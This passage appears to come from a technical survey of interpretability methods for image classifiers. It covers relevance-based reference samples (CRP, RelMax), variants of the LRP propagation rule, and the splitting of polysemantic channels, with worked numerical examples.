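Here x is the input and θ is the list of choices, which includes the output and any channels of interest. The factor mⱼ is 1 for a chosen unit and 0 for the others. In a layer where the researcher has chosen nothing, all the relevance passes through. Choosing a channel in a convolutional layer keeps the neurons at every position in that channel.

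In the small network, choosing h₁ gives the heatmap (4, 2), and choosing h₂ gives (4, −1). When the researcher chooses two channels, the heatmap shows the relevance that passed through either of them if they are in the same layer, but only the relevance that passed through both if they are in different layers.

Because relevance is conserved, the sum of a channel's heatmap is the channel's total contribution to the output, and the sum over part of the heatmap is the contribution from that part of the image. Achtibat and colleagues use these partial sums to draw what they call a concept atlas. They divide a photograph into patches of similar pixels and colour each patch by the channel with the most relevance there.

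They also use CRP to find which lower-layer channels contribute to a given channel. They propagate the channel's relevance to the layer below and rank the channels there by how much each receives. To go down another layer, they run a separate backward pass for each channel in between, because a single pass would merge the relevance that arrives through different channels.

To find out what a channel detects, the reader still needs to see other images that involve it.

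### From relevance to reference samples

RelMax scores an image by the relevance of the channel's neurons, combining the values in one of two ways:

T_sum(x) = Σᵢ Rᵢ(x|θ)

T_max(x) = maxᵢ Rᵢ(x|θ)

where i runs over the channel's positions. These are the same two options as for activation, but the sum now has a more definite meaning. It is the part of the output's score that passed through the channel. The full procedure goes as follows:

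1. Choose a channel, a dataset and an output.
2. Run each image forward through the network, then propagate the output's score back to the channel's layer.
3. Add up the relevance over the channel's positions, or take the largest value.
4. Sort the images from highest to lowest and keep the top k. Achtibat and colleagues mostly show eight.
5. Crop each image to the receptive field of the channel's most relevant neuron.
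6. Calculate the channel's heatmap on the crop, smooth it, and black out everything below 40 per cent of its highest value.

One backward pass gives the relevance of every unit in every layer, so a single run through the dataset ranks the images for all channels. Achtibat and colleagues timed this on 50,000 ImageNet photographs and all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16. Collecting the rankings took 27 minutes on a GeForce GTX 1080 Ti, a consumer graphics card from 2017, and preparing the masks took another 50 minutes. After that, explaining a new photograph with the stored pictures took less than a second.

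The cropping step uses a variant of LRP that ignores the weights. It starts at the chosen neuron and divides relevance equally among the inputs at every layer. Any pixel that receives relevance can influence the neuron, so these pixels make up its receptive field. Neurons near the edge of the image have smaller receptive fields, which is why some crops are rectangular.

Masking narrows each image further, to the part the channel responds to. In one photograph, a channel was responding to the stripes on a bird's breast, although the bright red spot on its head draws the eye immediately. In a photograph full of flowers, another channel was responding only to some red and orange pots in a corner. The researchers admit in a footnote that the full-size images had misled them too.

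However, the 40 per cent threshold can remove most of the relevance. Suppose ten pixels each have a relevance of 1 and a hundred pixels around them each have a relevance of 0.3. The surrounding pixels contribute 30 in total and the ten contribute only 10, but without smoothing, the mask would keep the ten and black out the hundred. A channel that responds to a broad texture with a few strong spots could therefore look like a spot detector.

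Cropping and masking work just as well on images chosen by activation, which is how the bird and the flowers were selected. If masked RelMax pictures are clearer than unmasked ActMax pictures, the masking may be the reason.

### When activation and relevance disagree

Achtibat and colleagues explain the difference between the two rankings with a neuron that has one positive and one negative weight. In its simplest form,

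y = max(0, x₁ − x₂)

where x₁ and x₂ are the activations of two earlier units. Suppose we want the input that best represents x₁, and the dataset has only two candidates. On the first, (x₁, x₂) = (5, 6). The total is −1, so y = 0 and neither unit gets any relevance. On the second, (x₁, x₂) = (3, 1). Here y = 2, and the LRP rule gives x₁ a relevance of (3/2) × 2 = 3 and x₂ a relevance of (−1/2) × 2 = −1. These add up to 2, as they should.

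ActMax picks the first input because its activation is higher (5 versus 3), while RelMax picks the second because its relevance is higher (3 versus 0). The first input activates x₁ more, but x₂ cancels its effect, so nothing reaches the rest of the network through this neuron.

A real unit feeds many neurons, and an input that one of them blocks may get through another, so the two rankings may be much closer than in the example. Achtibat and colleagues compared activation with relevance in one channel of a ResNet, a type of convolutional network in which some connections skip layers. Across the channel's neurons, average activation and average relevance had a correlation of only 0.11. For one strongly activating neuron, activation and relevance had a correlation of 0.55 across images. So activation was a moderately good guide to when that neuron mattered, but a poor guide to which of the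 channel's neurons mattered most. We can't tell from a correlation over all images how many of the top eight would change.

### Changing the output

The chosen output affects the result as much as the choice of unit. With the same two inputs and three different outputs, the relevance of x₁ is:

| Output | On (5, 6) | On (3, 1) | RelMax picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, x₁ − x₂) | 0 | 3 | (3, 1) |
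| max(0, x₁ + x₂) | 5 | 3 | (5, 6) |
| max(0, x₂ − x₁) | −5 | 0 | (3, 1) |

The activations of x₁ are 5 and 3 throughout, so ActMax always picks (5, 6). RelMax picks (5, 6) only for the second output, to which both units contribute positively.

In the third row, the unit x₁ can only count against this output, so the input that RelMax ranks highest is one on which x₁ has zero relevance. A researcher who looks at the pictures without the scores might mistake this input for a good example of how the network uses the unit. Sorting in the opposite direction would be more informative here, because it finds the input on which x₁ opposes the output most.

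For a classifier with many outputs, Achtibat and colleagues usually begin by calculating each image's relevance for its labelled class. This gives one mixed set of pictures per channel. They then average the channel's relevance over the images of each class to find the classes for which it is most relevant. For each of those classes, they rank the whole dataset again with that class as the output. A channel whose mixed pictures suggest "red" may then have one set for "strawberry" and another for "ambulance".

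A researcher could instead rank all the photographs labelled "ambulance" by activation. This takes less computation, but the channel might be responding to something else in the photographs, or its activation might lower the model's score for "ambulance". This method also requires labels, whereas RelMax can calculate relevance for "ambulance" on any photograph.

Doing this for every class would be slow because each output needs its own backward pass. With a thousand classes and 50,000 photographs, that would take 50 million backward passes. Looking only at the few classes that use a channel most keeps the number manageable.

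Since the calculation starts from the output's score, RelMax also favours images with high scores. Suppose a channel accounts for 5 per cent of a score of 20 on one photograph and 15 per cent of a score of 5 on another. Its relevance is 1 on the first and 0.75 on the second, so the first ranks higher, although the channel accounts for a larger share of the score on the second.

Achtibat and colleagues regard this as an advantage in most cases, because it filters out photographs that have little to do with the class. It becomes a problem when they add unfamiliar images to the dataset, as they did for a network trained only on birds. Photographs of one species have so much in common that it's hard to tell which shared feature a channel responds to, so they added everyday photographs from ImageNet to show the feature in other settings. But the bird network gives these photographs low scores,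 so they rarely rank among the most relevant images.

The remedy is to divide each unit's relevance by the sum of the absolute relevances in its layer:

R_norm = R / Σₖ |Rₖ|

After this change, many more ImageNet photographs appeared among the reference samples. According to the paper, the change also removes the filter, so a normalised ranking of the photographs most relevant to "puma", made without labels, may include some that the network doesn't classify as pumas.

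### Relevance in synthesised pictures

Görgün and colleagues use relevance in synthesis mainly to keep out features that occur alongside the one a unit detects. Their example is a unit in ResNet50 that responds to animals' ears. In an earlier layer, one neuron is active on the ears and another on the background. When they propagate relevance back from the ear unit, only the ears receive any. A method that copied the earlier activations without using relevance would draw the background as well.

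Their method, VITAL, needs a set of real reference images. For a class output, they take random photographs of the class. For a unit inside the network, they cut the training photographs into patches and keep the ones with the highest average activation, with no more than one patch from each photograph. At a few earlier layers, they then multiply the activation at every position by its relevance to the unit:

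B(x) = A(x) ⊙ R(x)

where ⊙ means multiplying the two grids position by position. The search adjusts the synthetic image until the values of B in each channel have the same distribution as they do for the reference images.

To compare two distributions, VITAL sorts the values. Suppose a channel has three positions, with values (3, 0, 1) on the synthetic image and (0, 5, 2) on a reference. VITAL matches the largest value with the largest, the second with the second, and so on. The targets for the three positions become (5, 0, 2), and the loss is the mean squared difference:

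[(3 − 5)² + (0 − 0)² + (1 − 2)²] / 3 ≈ 1.67

When there are several references, VITAL first averages their sorted values. The loss depends on how many strong values there are and how strong they are, but not on where they occur in the image. If the references have one strong value and the synthetic image has ten, the extra nine increase the loss, which is how VITAL avoids the repeated eyes and snouts that ordinary activation maximisation produces.

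The same property means the loss doesn't directly measure whether the parts are in the right places. Görgün and colleagues acknowledge that VITAL, like the methods they compare it with, has difficulty with complex spatial arrangements. They still add small penalties on total variation and on the length of the image, so some of the smoothness comes from the experimenter's choices.

Relevance has a narrower role in VITAL than in RelMax. VITAL chooses the patches for an inner unit by how strongly they activate it, and uses relevance only to determine which of their features the picture should reproduce. It therefore shows what activates the unit, and an input that does so without affecting the network's answer can still serve as a reference. The loss would also allow a researcher to choose the patches with RelMax, which would bring the method closer to showing how the network uses the unit.

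A class picture takes about 40 seconds, compared with 23 to 28 seconds for MACO, which fixes the strength of the waves. Pictures of inner units take two to three minutes, partly because computing relevance requires an extra backward pass.

### One notation for heatmaps and rankings

CRP and RelMax began as procedures for propagating, masking and summing relevance. In *Normalized Relevance Measure as a Unifying Framework*, Xiong, Schnake and colleagues (2026) object that a procedure doesn't define what it measures, and that the results for neurons in different layers may not be comparable. They start instead from walks, which are paths through the network that pass through one neuron in each layer. A walk's relevance is the share of the output that came through it.

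The small network at the beginning of this section has four walks, and their relevances are the four numbers inside the table: 4, 2, 4 and −1. Xiong and colleagues require the relevances of all walks to add up to 1, so each number has to be divided by 9. After that, the arithmetic is the same as for probabilities, except that some values are negative:

- The marginal relevance of h₁ is the sum over all walks through it, 4/9 + 2/9 = 2/3.
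- The joint relevance of pixel 1 and h₁ is the sum over the walks through both, which is 4/9.
- The conditional relevance of pixel 1 given h₁ is the joint relevance divided by the marginal, (4/9) / (2/3) = 2/3.

In these terms, a CRP heatmap for a channel shows the joint relevance of the channel and each pixel, and the sum that RelMax uses to rank images is the channel's marginal relevance. Both statements are true up to a constant factor, the output's score. Xiong and colleagues ignore such factors.

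They are right about a single heatmap, because multiplying every pixel by 9 doesn't change the picture. But RelMax compares different images, each with its own factor, so leaving the factor out removes the preference for confident predictions and can change the ranking.

Normalising by the signed sum also produces very large relevances when contributions almost cancel. If two units contribute 5 and −4.9 to a score of 0.1, their normalised relevances are 50 and −49. Achtibat and colleagues divide by the sum of the absolute values instead, which gives about 0.51 and −0.49. A RelMax ranking based on the signed version could fill up with images on which large contributions almost cancel.

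The new notation is most useful for questions about several layers at once. Three layers with 512 channels each have about 134 million combinations of one channel per layer, and a channel that looks unimportant alone may matter a lot in combination with another. Xiong and colleagues calculate the relevance of any combination by multiplying and adding layer by layer, without listing the walks. They used this method on VGG-16 to find groups of interacting channels that analysing one layer at a time might miss. Their definition assumes a network without skip connections, but they convert other architectures into this form by copying values from layer to layer.

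### Transformers

The LRP rule assumes that a neuron multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, which isn't true in a transformer's attention layers. There, each position collects information from the others by multiplying their values by attention weights, and the network computes both from the input. If an attention weight of 0.5 multiplies a value of 4, the product is 2, but the basic rule doesn't determine how much of that 2 to assign to each factor.

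*AttnLRP* (2024) extends LRP to these layers. It divides the relevance of such a product equally between the factors, so each gets 1 in this example. It uses a linear approximation around the current input for the softmax that produces the attention weights. Relevance then reaches every neuron inside the transformer, so RelMax can use it to rank inputs.

The equal split is a reasonable convention, but one could instead treat the attention weights as constants, which would give all the relevance to the values and none to the calculation of the weights. The two conventions could produce quite different reference samples for a unit that helps determine the attention weights.

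### How much depends on the propagation rule

Even for convolutional networks, there are several versions of the LRP rule. The basic one divides by zⱼ, which may be close to zero. The ε rule adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as zⱼ:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ / (zⱼ + ε · sign(zⱼ)) · Rⱼ

The z⁺ rule counts only positive contributions:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σᵢ zᵢⱼ⁺ · Rⱼ

where zᵢⱼ⁺ means zᵢⱼ if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

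The example y = max(0, x₁ − x₂) shows how much the choice can matter. Adding two more inputs to the dataset gives the following relevances for x₁:

| Input | y | Basic rule | ε rule (ε = 0.5) | z⁺ rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 6) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (3, 1) | 2 | 3 | 2.4 | 2 |
| (7, 6) | 1 | 7 | 4.7 | 1 |
| (6.01, 6) | 0.01 | 6.01 | 0.12 | 0.01 |

With the basic rule, RelMax now picks (7, 6), and so does ActMax. The relevance of x₁ is simply x₁ whenever the output is above zero, because the y in the denominator cancels the y that the calculation started with. So for this neuron, the basic rule only removes the inputs on which the neuron is off and ranks the rest by activation. The ε rule also picks (7, 6). Only the z⁺ rule still prefers (3, 1), the input on which x₁ has the largest effect on the output. (The value of 0.5 for ε is much larger than researchers would normally use, but it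 makes the effect visible.)

The last row shows how relevance can jump under the basic rule. At (6.01, 6) the rule gives x₁ a relevance of 6.01, but if x₁ falls to 5.99, the output switches off and the relevance drops to 0. A deep network has many neurons that can switch on or off like this. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) measured the effect on VGG-16 with a perturbation of standard deviation 0.00001. The heatmap from the basic rule changed by 1.5 per cent, while those from the other rules changed by 0.06 to 0.11 per cent.

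The z⁺ rule is steadier, but it leaves out part of what the network does. On the input (3, 1), it gives all the relevance to x₁ and none to x₂, even though removing x₂ would raise the output from 2 to 3. The basic rule gives x₂ the correct −1 but gives x₁ a relevance of 3, even though removing x₁ would lower the output by only 2. As Gibaru and Nyiri emphasise, relevance divides up the existing output and doesn't predict how the output would respond to a change.

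Achtibat and colleagues combine the rules, as is common practice. In their main image classifiers, they use the ε rule for the fully connected layers, the z⁺ rule for most convolutional layers, and an equal split for the first convolutional layer. They also rewrite parts of the network before applying the rules, for example by merging normalisation layers into their neighbours, because two networks that compute the same function can otherwise have different relevances. The network under study does not determine which rules to use or how to rewrite it.

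In VGG-16, every layer with weights after the last convolutional layer is fully connected, so under this combination the relevance of a channel in that last convolutional layer comes from the ε rule. In networks of this kind, the ε rule gives nearly the same result as multiplying the activation by the gradient of the output. A RelMax ranking for these channels is therefore close to a ranking by activation times gradient, and most of what is specific to LRP affects only the masks and the channels in earlier layers.

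### Do the later layers still count?

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) make a more serious criticism in *When Explanations Lie*. They studied many methods that modify the backward pass, including versions of LRP, and found that most produce heatmaps that hardly depend on the later layers. Such a heatmap can't explain why the network chose one class over another, because the network makes that choice in the later layers.

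The cause is a property of repeated averaging, which a small calculation can show. Under the z⁺ rule, each neuron divides its relevance in proportions that are never negative and add up to 1. Take layers of two neurons each, and suppose that at every layer the first neuron passes 70 per cent of its relevance to the first neuron below and 30 per cent to the second, while the second neuron passes on 40 and 60 per cent. Start once with all the relevance on the first neuron and once with all of it on the second:

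| Layers passed | Starting from the first neuron | Starting from the second neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 3 | (0.58, 0.42) | (0.56, 0.44) |

The difference is multiplied by 0.3 at every layer. After three layers the two results are nearly the same, although they started from opposite ends. If the two starting points stood for different classes, their heatmaps would be almost identical.

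For RelMax, the damage depends on where the channel is. If the difference between classes has vanished by the time relevance reaches a channel, the channel's relevance is approximately

Rᵢ(x|y) ≈ cᵢ(x) · S(x, y)

Here cᵢ(x) is a share that doesn't depend on the class, and S(x, y) is the total relevance that entered the convolutional layers, roughly the score of class y. The pictures for "puma" and "spider's web" would still differ, but mainly because different photographs score highly for the two classes. This difference wouldn't show that the network uses the channel differently for each class, and it would disappear after normalisation.

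The problem largely doesn't affect channels in the last convolutional layer, because the ε rule allows negative proportions, which don't average differences away. Suppose one neuron passes 150 per cent of its relevance to the first of two neurons below and −50 per cent to the second, and another neuron does the reverse. Relevance that starts at (1, 0) becomes (1.5, −0.5), and relevance that starts at (0, 1) becomes (−0.5, 1.5), so the difference between the two cases doubles. This also magnifies noise, and Achtibat and colleagues say they don't use the ε rule everywhere because it gives noisy attributions in very deep networks.

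The masks are more vulnerable than the rankings because CRP draws the mask for a late channel by passing relevance down through many z⁺ layers. Two channels that respond at the same position could then get similar masks, and these may partly highlight whatever strongly activates the early layers. Heatmaps for channels that respond at different positions would still differ, because each convolutional neuron passes relevance only to its own receptive field.

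Gibaru and Nyiri partly answer the complaint that the LRP rules are arbitrary by deriving them from an optimisation principle. If a neuron has two inputs that contribute 3 and 1, their proportions are p = (0.75, 0.25). A backward pass that conserves relevance could divide it in any proportions q that add up to 1. Gibaru and Nyiri choose the q that minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence from p. An even split has a divergence of 0.14, and only q = p, which is the LRP division, has a divergence of zero. They prove the same for the whole network and recover the z⁺ rule, the basic rule and a third family that weights positive and negative contributions separately. The basic rule needs an extended definition of the divergence because its proportions can be negative.

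The result justifies LRP better than an analogy with flowing water would, but it doesn't settle which rule to use. The minimum divergence is zero because the backward proportions copy the reference proportions p, so the rule depends almost entirely on p. Using positive contributions as the reference gives the z⁺ rule, which tends to average away the later layers. The paper describes the different rules as different choices of reference. It also shows that measuring the divergence over individual connections, instead of over the proportions at each neuron, gives another rule, called Sinkhorn Relevance Propagation.

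Their experiments suggest that the choice of rule should depend on the network. On VGG-16, all the rules conserved the output almost exactly but differed in how well they located the relevant object, how strongly they depended on the class, and how much relevance they left to the added constants. On ConvNeXt-Tiny, a newer convolutional network whose hidden values can be negative, the z⁺ rule lost part of the output. A new rule, which sets each neuron's balance between positive and negative contributions according to how active the neuron is, did best on this network in their test of whether the heatmap identifies the pixels that matter.

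## Case studies of single channels

The simplest way to compare activation with relevance is to rank the same photographs by each measure for one channel and show the two top-ranked sets side by side. Achtibat and colleagues did this for several channels. The two sets often share a theme, but a reader who saw only one would describe the channel differently from a reader who saw only the other.

### Cars, artichokes and alligators

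Channel 350 is in the second-to-last convolutional layer of VGG-16 (features.26 in the software). The photographs that activate it most show brightly coloured cars and vegetables with a coarse surface pattern. Achtibat and colleagues also averaged its activation over each class. Eight of the ten classes with the highest averages are vehicles, such as "ambulance", "fire truck" and "pickup", and the other two are "banana" and "artichoke".

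The RelMax pictures show grey vehicles and reptile scales, and the channel is most relevant for "alligator", "limousine" and "crocodile". Both rankings connect it with vehicles and coarse patterns, but one would expect the network to use it to recognise ambulances and artichokes from the ActMax pictures, and mainly reptiles and limousines from the RelMax pictures. The researchers' explanation is that bananas and artichokes have roughly the texture of reptile scales, but in stronger colours.

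Channel 350 is the second most relevant channel in its layer for the alligator photograph at the top of the RelMax ranking, with 5.1 per cent of the total absolute relevance. It comes 27th for the ambulance photograph at the top of the ActMax ranking, with 0.8 per cent. The researchers conclude that it made no significant contribution there, but 0.8 per cent is four times an equal share, which would be about 0.2 per cent in a layer of 512 channels.

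These percentages can't show that RelMax's photograph is the better one, because they measure the same quantity that RelMax maximises. They do show how large the gap between activation and relevance can be. On the photograph that activated the channel most in the whole dataset, LRP assigned higher relevance to 26 other channels in the same layer.

The claim about grey is less secure. Most alligators are greyish, so a channel that helps to recognise them would have grey reference samples even if colour did not affect it. One could test the claim by recolouring an alligator in an image and measuring whether the channel's relevance changes.

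### Green or yellow

The most convincing comparison comes from the first layer of a ResNet34 that classifies birds, because its weights correspond to pixel colours and anyone can check them. Channels 38 and 55 both activate strongly for green, and their ActMax pictures are green, but the RelMax pictures for channel 55 are yellow. On a photograph with green and yellow parts, both channels activate strongly on the green, but channel 55 has its highest relevance on a yellow patch and channel 38 on a green one.

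Part of the difference comes from the channels' weights. Both channels have large positive weights for green, but channel 38 also has strong negative weights for red, while channel 55 has them for blue. Yellow light is a mixture of red and green, so it suppresses channel 38 but not channel 55. Achtibat and colleagues confirmed this with small patches of uniform colour. Adding red to a green patch sharply reduced channel 38's activation but barely changed channel 55's.

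Some invented weights show how a channel that activates most for green could matter mainly for yellow. Let one channel have weights of −0.1, 1 and −1 for red, green and blue, and let the other have −1, 1 and 0:

| Colour (red, green, blue) | First channel (like 55) | Second channel (like 38) | First minus second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green (0, 1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Yellow (1, 1, 0) | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
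| White (1, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

ActMax picks green for both channels. But a later unit that subtracts the second channel from the first responds only to yellow, so the first channel gets relevance through that unit only when the patch is yellow. The real network may combine its channels differently, but the example shows that the activation and relevance rankings can both be right, because the network can use a channel that responds most to green to detect yellow.

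### Four channels that respond to buttons

Two channels that activate on the same things may look redundant. To find such pairs, Achtibat and colleagues took 40 reference samples for each channel. For each sample, they listed both channels' activations at every position and calculated the cosine between the two lists. The cosine is 1 if the two channels are active in the same places in the same proportions, and 0 if they are never active in the same place. They averaged the cosine over both channels' reference samples to get one similarity score per pair.

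In the last convolutional layer of a VGG-16, this method produced a cluster of channels whose pictures show keyboard keys, telephone dials, round buttons and roofing shingles. The researchers then examined four of them on photographs of remote controls and laptops. All four activated on the buttons in both kinds of photograph, but their relevance for the correct class differed:

| Channel | What its pictures show | Relevance for "remote control" | Relevance for "laptop" |
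|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Round buttons | Positive | Negative |
| 94 | Round buttons | Positive | Negative |
| 357 | Keyboard keys | Negative | Positive |
| 446 | Round and angular buttons | About zero | Zero or slightly negative |

Channel 446 was highly relevant for a third class, "typewriter keyboard". Merging the four channels because they activate together would lose a distinction that the network seems to use.

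The signs in the table are more trustworthy than most relevance scores because relevance in this last convolutional layer is close to activation times gradient. A negative value for channel 357 therefore means roughly that weakening the channel would raise the score for "remote control", which an experiment could test. The researchers illustrate the pattern with example photographs but don't report how often it holds across each class.

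The same method found four channels that respond to the legs of dogs and other animals. Channels 328 and 282 are relevant for light fur, and channels 139 and 359 for darker fur. Within each pair, the first responds to long hair and the second to short hair. Achtibat and colleagues say they "might have identified" a group of channels that divides one concept in this way.

### How far the two rankings agree

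Ranking reference samples by the sum of a channel's values over all positions can give different results from ranking them by the largest value, and the difference tends to be greater for ActMax than for RelMax. For channel 323 in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, both RelMax sets and the ActMax set ranked by sum have a maritime theme, but the ActMax set ranked by maximum mostly shows the legs of long-haired dogs. On average, the channel is most relevant for classes such as "scuba diver", "sea snake" and "tiger shark".

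For channel 126, one layer earlier, ActMax fails with the sum instead. The pictures it picks this way show round shapes and the colour orange, while the other three sets show bow ties and neckties.

The sum suits water, which covers much of a photograph, and the maximum suits a compact bow tie, but a researcher can't tell which to use before knowing what the channel detects. According to earlier work cited by Achtibat and colleagues, the sum suits simple concepts and the maximum suits complex ones. Following that rule here would have led to the wrong choice, since the channel that needed the sum is in the later layer. But the two ActMax rankings disagreed with each other in both cases, so a researcher who compared them would at least have known not to trust either one alone.

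Achtibat and colleagues also measured how much the sets of reference samples overlapped in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, using sets of 8 and sets of 32. The two RelMax sets, one ranked by sum and one by maximum, generally shared more samples than the two ActMax sets. ActMax and RelMax agreed best when both used the sum, but even then their average overlap was below 0.3, or about two samples in a set of eight.

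An overlap of 0.3 is far more than chance, because two random sets of eight from 50,000 photographs would almost never share one. The remaining photographs may still show the same concept. Red stripes occur in almost every photograph, so two rankings for a red-stripe detector could have no top photographs in common and still lead to the same description. The researchers give this as the reason for the low overlaps in early layers. In later layers, a channel may respond to something rarer, such as trumpets, which makes overlap more informative.

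The correlations of 0.11 and 0.55 between activation and relevance come from one channel and one neuron, so neither describes a typical channel. The 0.11 correlation concerns which positions in the channel matter, not which photographs rank highest. The 0.55 correlation does compare photographs. Its square is 0.30, so a straight-line fit to activation would explain about 30 per cent of the variation in that neuron's relevance.

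RelMax's ranking depends less on the choice between the sum and the maximum, which is an advantage because that choice is arbitrary. But a stable ranking can still be wrong, as it would be if a program returned the same eight photographs for every channel.

Some of the stability may come from RelMax's preference for photographs with high scores. Take two photographs, A with a score of 20 and B with a score of 5, and suppose that a channel has these shares of the score:

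| | Photograph A | Photograph B |
|---|---|---|
| Whole channel's share | 6% | 12% |
| Strongest neuron's share | 2% | 1% |
| Whole channel's relevance | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Strongest neuron's relevance | 0.4 | 0.05 |

When ranking by share, the sum puts B first and the maximum puts A first. Both put A first when ranking by relevance, because A's score is four times as high. ActMax doesn't use the score, so the two RelMax sets could agree more than the two ActMax sets partly because they contain the same easy photographs. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that measuring which ranking explains a concept better is hard. Evidence of correctness has to come from outside the rankings, for example from the colour weights of channel 55.

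### Units with several meanings

Channel 350 is polysemantic. It responds to both cars and coarse patterns, so no single label fits it. A milder complication arises when a unit responds to several facets, or versions, of one concept. For example, an apple detector may respond to red apples, green apples and apples cut in half. In either case, a few pictures may not show everything the unit responds to.

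The highest-ranked pictures tend to hide some of a unit's meanings. Suppose a unit has activations of 9 to 10 on dogs and 7 to 8 on mazes. If the dataset contains hundreds of dogs, the eight highest-ranked pictures will all show dogs, and a reader won't learn about the mazes. RelMax has the same problem when one meaning regularly gets more relevance than the other.

A synthesised image can omit some of the patterns a unit responds to, or mix them together. If a unit responds to both dogs and mazes, gradient ascent may produce only a dog. When the target is a whole channel, it can also draw fur in one corner and maze walls in another, because each position contributes separately to the sum being maximised. A reader can't tell from such an image whether the unit needs both patterns together or would respond to either one alone.

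Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, suspected that this kind of mixing was one reason why synthesised pictures looked so incoherent. A search for "bell pepper" might be drawing pieces of a red pepper in one area and pieces of a green one in another. Their remedy was to start the search separately for each facet:

1. Collect the photographs for the unit. For a class neuron, these are the roughly 1,300 training photographs of the class.
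2. Record each photograph's 4,096 activations in a late layer of the network, which was CaffeNet.
3. Compress these lists to two numbers each, so that similar photographs lie close together on a map.
4. Divide the map into ten clusters with k-means, a procedure that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre and moves the centres until they settle.
5. Average the 15 photographs nearest each centre, and start activation maximisation from that blurry average.

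For "bell pepper", this gave separate pictures of red, yellow and green peppers. For "grocery store", it gave rows of produce, a scene with a cashier, and a shop front seen from the car park. The network classified some of the "grocery store" pictures as "custard apple" or "fig" first and "grocery store" second. The training photographs are similarly ambiguous, since many of the grocery store ones show mostly fruit.

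The clusters for a class neuron come from the labelled photographs, so they mainly show what kinds of photograph the class contains. They don't show that the neuron distinguishes these kinds or responds to all of them. The search provides some evidence on this because it doesn't always preserve the kind it starts from. When it started from stuffed peppers, it produced whole ones. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the neuron may give little weight to the stuffing, but also that the search may reach whole peppers more easily because they are more common.

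For neurons inside the network, they used the 1,000 of 50,000 validation photographs that activated each neuron most. They saw no clear facets in the first two layers. From the third layer on, the facets differed first in rotation and colour, then in the number of objects, and eventually in the kind of object. They chose these examples by hand to show a variety of neurons.

The image generated for one neuron in the first fully connected layer looked like a cross between a turtle and a scuba diver. The 15 photographs that activated the neuron most also included whales and sharks. The neuron could be polysemantic, meaning that it responds to several unrelated concepts, or could detect a single concept, which the researchers call "something underwater". They tried LRP and another attribution method, but neither settled the question. The difficulty is partly one of language, because whether the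 concepts count as unrelated depends on whether an observer can think of a word that covers them all.

The number of pictures per unit also depends on the number of clusters, which the experimenter sets in advance. Nguyen and colleagues regarded finding the true number of facets as an open problem.

### Separate pictures for each class

RelMax's class-by-class rankings can also separate a unit's meanings. Achtibat and colleagues give the example of channel 457 in the last convolutional layer of VGG-16. Its mixed set of pictures contains many kinds of objects and suggests the colour red. The channel is most relevant for the classes "strawberry", "ambulance" and "hen", and the sets for these classes show red berries, red stripes on vehicles, and the red fleshy growths on hens' heads.

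Separating the classes makes their shared features easier to see. Berries, vehicles and poultry have little in common except their colour, so "red" is a more plausible description of the channel than "fruit" or "vehicle". Channel 209 in the same layer is most relevant for "thimble", "chain mail" and "limpkin", a speckled wading bird. The researchers conclude that it detects a regular texture of dots.

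Sets with nothing in common would suggest a polysemantic channel. For channel 350, one could compare the set for "limousine" with the set for "alligator". But the method divides the pictures by output rather than by meaning, so if a channel helps to recognise one class in two unrelated ways, both kinds of picture end up in the same set. Two sets that look unrelated may also have something in common that the observer hasn't noticed.

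### Splitting a unit by its inputs

Another approach is to trace a unit's activation back to its inputs. A unit that responds to both dogs and mazes probably gets its input from different lower units in the two cases, so this should separate them without class labels. *PURE* (2024) takes the photographs that activate a neuron most and runs a partial backward pass from the neuron on each one to get a list of how much each lower-level neuron contributed. It then clusters the lists with k-means.

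Suppose there are only two lower neurons, one for fur and one for parallel lines. Two dog photographs might have contributions of (9, 1) and (8, 2), and two maze photographs might have (1, 8) and (2, 9). k-means puts the dogs in one cluster and the mazes in the other. *PURE* treats each cluster as a separate "virtual" neuron with its own circuit, the set of lower neurons that feed it. In its example, it splits one neuron into a virtual neuron for "hairy dog" and another for "maze".

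The method has two weaknesses. k-means returns as many clusters as the researcher requests, so the method would find several meanings even in a neuron that has only one. It also starts from the most activating photographs, so it can't find a meaning that is missing from them.

The virtual neurons also aren't part of the network. Hesse, Fischer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Disentangling Polysemantic Channels in Convolutional Neural Networks* that this makes it difficult or impossible to synthesise a picture for each one. They therefore replace a polysemantic channel in the network itself with separate channels, without changing the network's output.

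They first look for channels that are relevant to more than one class. They calculate relevance as activation times gradient, and count a channel as relevant to a class if it has more than 3 per cent of the class's total in over three quarters of the training photographs. A channel that is relevant to two classes might still have a single meaning, such as fur for two breeds of dog. So for each class, they average the contribution of each channel in the previous layer. If the two lists of averages have a cosine similarity below 0.5, they treat the channel as polysemantic.

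Channel 1660 in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-50 is relevant to "digital clock" and "cauliflower", with a similarity of 0.47. The image patches that activate it most include both clocks and cauliflowers, and a picture synthesised with MACO contains parts of both.

To split the channel, Hesse and colleagues sort its incoming weights into three groups: those that matter mainly for clocks, those that matter mainly for cauliflowers, and the rest. Write u₁, u₂ and s for what the three groups contribute on a given photograph, so that the original activation, before any negative total becomes zero, is u₁ + u₂ + s. The new channels are

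c₁ = u₁ + s

c₂ = u₂ + s

c₃ = s

and the original value is c₁ + c₂ − c₃. The third channel is there because the first two both include s, which would otherwise count twice. If a clock photograph gives u₁ = 5, u₂ = −0.5 and s = 0.2, the original channel has a value of 4.7. The clock channel has 5.2, the cauliflower channel has −0.3 and the third has 0.2, and indeed 5.2 − 0.3 − 0.2 = 4.7.

Hesse and colleagues split every channel in the layer that met their definition, and tested the new channels on photographs they hadn't used for the splitting. On photographs of its own class, each new channel responded much like the original, with average activations of 114 and 125 per cent of the original's. On photographs of the other class, the averages were −9 and −21 per cent. The third channel stayed near zero. One would expect values above 100 per cent if the weights for the other class had slightly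 lowered the original channel's activation, as in the clock example.

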